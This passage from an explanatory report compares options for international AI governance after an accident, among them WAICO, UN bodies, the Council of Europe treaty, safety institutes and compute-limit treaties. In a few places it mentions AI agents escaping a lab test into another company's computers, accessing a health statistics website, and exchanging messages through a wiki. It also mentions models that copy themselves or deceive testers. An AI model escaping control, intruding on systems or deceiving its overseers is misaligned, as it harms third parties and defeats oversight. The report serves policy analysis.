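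WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the organization that discusses an accident involving its system. The IAEA's experience suggests that an organization needs experts whom rival governments trust, and WAICO will have to earn that trust from governments that are not members.

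### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs decline to recommend policies because they think doing so would politicize the evidence.

Governments discuss the panel's findings in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue is open to all 193 UN members, and the United States sent a White House adviser. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An organization that offered only safety rules might therefore struggle to interest many of the governments it needed.

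The dialogue may currently meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. If an accident happened that summer, governments could not take it to the dialogue unless the General Assembly extended the mandate. Magliveras argues that these UN processes cannot lead to binding law. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can adopt binding rules, but the General Assembly could still open separate treaty negotiations, as it did for cybercrime.

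### A European treaty and a network of testers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has already written a binding treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the European Union and the United States signed on the first day. It requires parties to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

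The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras counted none in August 2026. The European Commission has proposed that the EU conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU's consent would count toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

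The treaty would help only a little after an accident. It calls for parties to share useful information about AI's effects on human rights, but sets no deadline for a warning. It exempts national defence, lets governments exclude national security, and covers tests of unreleased systems only if they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent broke into patients' medical records would probably meet that condition, but one in which an agent stole test answers from another company might not.

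Changing the treaty would also be difficult, because an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it. With 40 parties, one government that did nothing could block an amendment that the other 39 wanted. This requirement is stricter than the one that kept the SOLAS amendments of 1966 to 1973 from entering into force.

Government testing institutes have more of the technical knowledge. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. Its members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 on whether AI agents leak sensitive data or assist with fraud. The American institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. After an accident, the institutes could probably work out what went wrong faster than any UN body. But each institute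 answers to its own government, and the network has no power to adopt rules or make an institute share what it knows.

| Body | Mandate | Membership | Experts and drafts | Procedure for binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Civilian AI, with priority for access and training | 38 founding states, without the United States | Secretariat still to come | Two-thirds votes, but no clear power to bind |
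| UN scientific panel | Evidence on AI | 40 individual experts | Scientific reports, no draft rules | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | AI governance in general | All 193 UN members | Written submissions, no draft rules | None; one session left |
| Council of Europe treaty | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Mostly European and allied signatories, without China | A finished treaty | Every party must accept an amendment |
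| Testing institutes | Measuring and testing advanced models | Nine countries and the EU at launch, without China | Strong technical staff | None |

Combining these bodies would not be enough. The UN has the broadest membership and the institutes have the best access to models, but no agreement connects the two, and neither can make standards binding.

### Using the organizations that already exist

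Governments could handle some AI accidents through existing international organizations. If software flew an airliner into a mountain, ICAO's rules on accident investigation would apply, and its Council could amend the airworthiness standards. If an AI system caused a reactor accident, the duty to warn in the 1986 convention would still apply. Countries would have to report a dangerous outbreak to the WHO even if someone had used AI to design the pathogen.

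Shipping has the clearest current example. In 2018 the IMO began to check which of its rules assume that a ship has a crew on board. In 2025 its Maritime Safety Committee set a timetable for a code on autonomous cargo ships. Members would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and begin work on a mandatory one in 2028. They plan to adopt the mandatory version by July 2030, and it would take effect in January 2032.

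That would be almost 14 years after the review began. A collision could speed things up, as the ferry disasters did. Governments agreed to make the safety management code mandatory only six months after it became a recommendation, although its content had been in dispute for years. The IMO's members would start from a similar position on autonomous ships, with a committee that knows the subject and tacit acceptance to bring the rule into force.

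The WHO's authority over AI in hospitals is less certain. It can adopt regulations on diagnostic procedures for international use, which might cover a program that reads X-rays. But members have never used this power, and some would probably object that the drafters meant only laboratory methods in 1946. The WHO could publish guidance much more easily.

This approach fails when an AI system causes harm outside a regulated industry, or in several industries at once. Suppose one company's model plans ship routes, sorts patients in emergency rooms and schedules aircraft maintenance, and an update makes it ignore certain alarms. The IMO, the WHO and ICAO could each examine the failures in its own field, but none would have clear authority to question the developer about the update or to warn users in the other two fields.

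None of these organizations covers the incidents that would most justify an AI organization. One such incident is an agent escaping from a laboratory's test and entering another company's computers, as happened to Hugging Face. The agent that opened files on an Australian health statistics website did not cause a disease outbreak, so the International Health Regulations did not apply.NEAR misses inside a laboratory are not covered either, nor is the discovery, before a model's release, that it can copy itself or deceive its testers.

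### How the main proposals would work after an accident

The main proposals would have quite different effects if an AI agent escaped during a test in one country and disabled the control software of an electricity grid in another.

The best-known proposal is an AI equivalent of the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deploy their models. After the grid failure, it could send inspectors to the laboratory, read the agent's records and stop the company from using the model.

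International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors verify that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but on reactor safety the agency relies on standards, voluntary expert missions and peer review. An AI agency that could shut down a model would need authority that governments have never given the IAEA over a reactor. An AI agency with the IAEA's safety role would be easier to create, and would mainly help governments share warnings and write rules.

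*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modeled partly on ICAO. It would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of individual companies or models. Auditors would check whether a government had adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries or to export advanced chips to those countries.

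After the grid failure, the organization would ask whether the laboratory's government had supervised it properly. If it had not, the country could lose its certificate, and its companies would lose customers and chips. Aviation provides some evidence that such pressure works. In May 2021 the United States found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

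The effectiveness of a threat to restrict trade depends on who makes it. The United States could pressure Mexico because Mexican airlines needed the American market. A group of smaller countries would find it much harder to give up American AI products, and they could not withhold chips that American companies design. Certification would therefore work best against countries that already depend on the organization's leading members.

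Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a much stricter treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race towards AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to place any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring.

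The three limits fit together. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. A hidden cluster just below the 16-chip limit would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations, but about five years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody could train a small model without being monitored, but would need more chips to train a large one quickly.

This treaty aims to prevent the grid failure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times the proposed maximum. The treaty would have made it illegal to train the models that broke into Hugging Face. By Downs and his co-authors' measure, it is by far the deepest of the proposals, because it would require the leading companies to give up their main line of business. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does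 not yet exist.

The least ambitious option is to prepare a treaty text now and decide later whether to create an organization. The treaty could require a government to warn others when an AI system developed on its territory gains unauthorized access to computers abroad or escapes its developer's control. Governments could leave the text unadopted until an accident gave them a reason to act, as they did with the IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl.

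Some of the preparation has been done. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025. Under its definitions, an incident has led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly do so. The grid failure would clearly be an incident. The agents that used a German wiki to exchange messages would be at most a hazard, so a treaty limited to incidents would not have covered them. China and Russia are not OECD members, and a draft they had helped to write would be more useful in a crisis.

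A notification treaty would be useful because other countries would learn what to look for while the same agent, or copies of it, might still be active. It would not repair the grid or punish anyone. Like the channel between Washington and Beijing, it would work only if companies told their own governments first, so it would also need national reporting laws.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

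Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is harder to inspect. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that much takes a large industrial plant. A trained AI model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't be sure they have found every copy.

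Training a large model is easier to detect than copying one because it takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make, and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count those chips and compare manufacturers' records with those of data centres. But a count shows only how much computing a company could do. To find out whether the company had used its chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, inspectors would need access to commercially valuable records, or hardware that could report on its own use without revealing that commercial information.

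The objection is therefore strong against a treaty that limits development and weaker against the other proposals. Certification involves inspecting regulators, who have offices, laws and budgets. The 1986 conventions had no inspectors. But notification still depends on someone noticing the problem, and an AI agent's intrusion is harder to trace than radiation.

### Whether early rules would become outdated

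Rules written for the AI of 2026 could be useless a few years later, especially limits on computing power. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability. After five years, a company could stay within the 10²⁴ limit while training a model that would have required 32 times as much computing when the treaty was adopted. Companies could therefore build increasingly dangerous systems without breaking a fixed limit.

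Governments can reduce this problem by keeping general duties in the treaty and putting numbers and definitions in an annex that they can change quickly. The plastic explosives convention does this for its list of marking chemicals, and an AI treaty could do the same for computing limits or the list of events that require a warning.

Even with a fast procedure for changing rules, the political difficulty remains, because governments that know a committee can tighten a limit later may refuse to accept the treaty or insist on a veto. An expiry date would force members to review the rules, but a country that disliked them could wait for them to lapse. The danger of being stuck with old rules is modest for a duty to warn, since a warning about a harmful system will still be useful when the technology has changed. That danger is a better reason to hesitate over detailed technical standards.

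### Rival blocs and absent powers

WAICO has an American counterpart, Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The United States launched it in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by the following summer. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that they could not belong to the American coalition and also join initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

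A new AI organization led by either power could deepen this division. Companies might choose the bloc with weaker rules, and each side might suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Two organizations could also investigate the same accident and blame different countries.

The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA during the Cold War, which gives some reason to think that rivals can share an organization. WAICO and Pax Silica deal mostly with access to technology and supply chains, and neither has a procedure for AI accidents, so a short notification treaty would not duplicate them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If governments could not agree on one organization, WAICO and Pax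 Silica could at least use the same definitions and report forms, so that each bloc could understand the other's warnings.

The leading states might also refuse to join anything that binds them. By the figures Tanner and colleagues cite, a treaty without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and a treaty with neither the United States nor China would cover about a tenth. Their absence would defeat the purpose of a limit on training, because the dangerous work could continue in countries outside the treaty.

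A treaty on reporting could achieve more without them. Each member could require every company that sells AI in its market to report incidents, wherever the company is based, and then share the reports with other members. OpenAI has already filed a report in Europe under European law. If Australia had belonged to such a treaty, it might have received its own warning through another member, or passed one on to others. Companies could still withhold a product from members' markets, though leaving a market as large as Europe would be costly. The requirement would also be hard to apply to internal models that nobody sells.

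### Whether it takes a disaster to create the organization

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, has proposed an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. But in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023), he argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. Governments would have to change those incentives or wait for a crisis. If he is right, an organization meant to speed up the response to a disaster might not exist until after the disaster.

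The IAEA's history supports him, but it also shows how slow that sequence can be, even when everyone understands how dangerous the technology is. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the year after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. President Eisenhower suggested a more modest agency in 1953. Governments adopted its statute in 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957, almost 12 years after the bombing.

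But governments have often founded weaker bodies without a disaster. They adopted the IMO's founding treaty in 1948 largely to settle questions of standards and trade, and widened its work after the Torrey Canyon spill. China signed WAICO's agreement only a year after proposing the organization. These organizations required little of their members at first, which is probably why governments could agree on them. Chesterman's argument applies best to an agency with the power to inspect laboratories or halt their work.

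A small permanent secretariat would cost governments much less. It would collect incident reports, bring technical experts together and keep a draft treaty up to date, and governments could give it more authority if an accident changed their minds. The General Assembly could assign this work to an existing UN office without waiting for a founding treaty. The second session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027 coincides with a high-level UN review of digital cooperation, and governments will have to decide around then whether to continue the dialogue.
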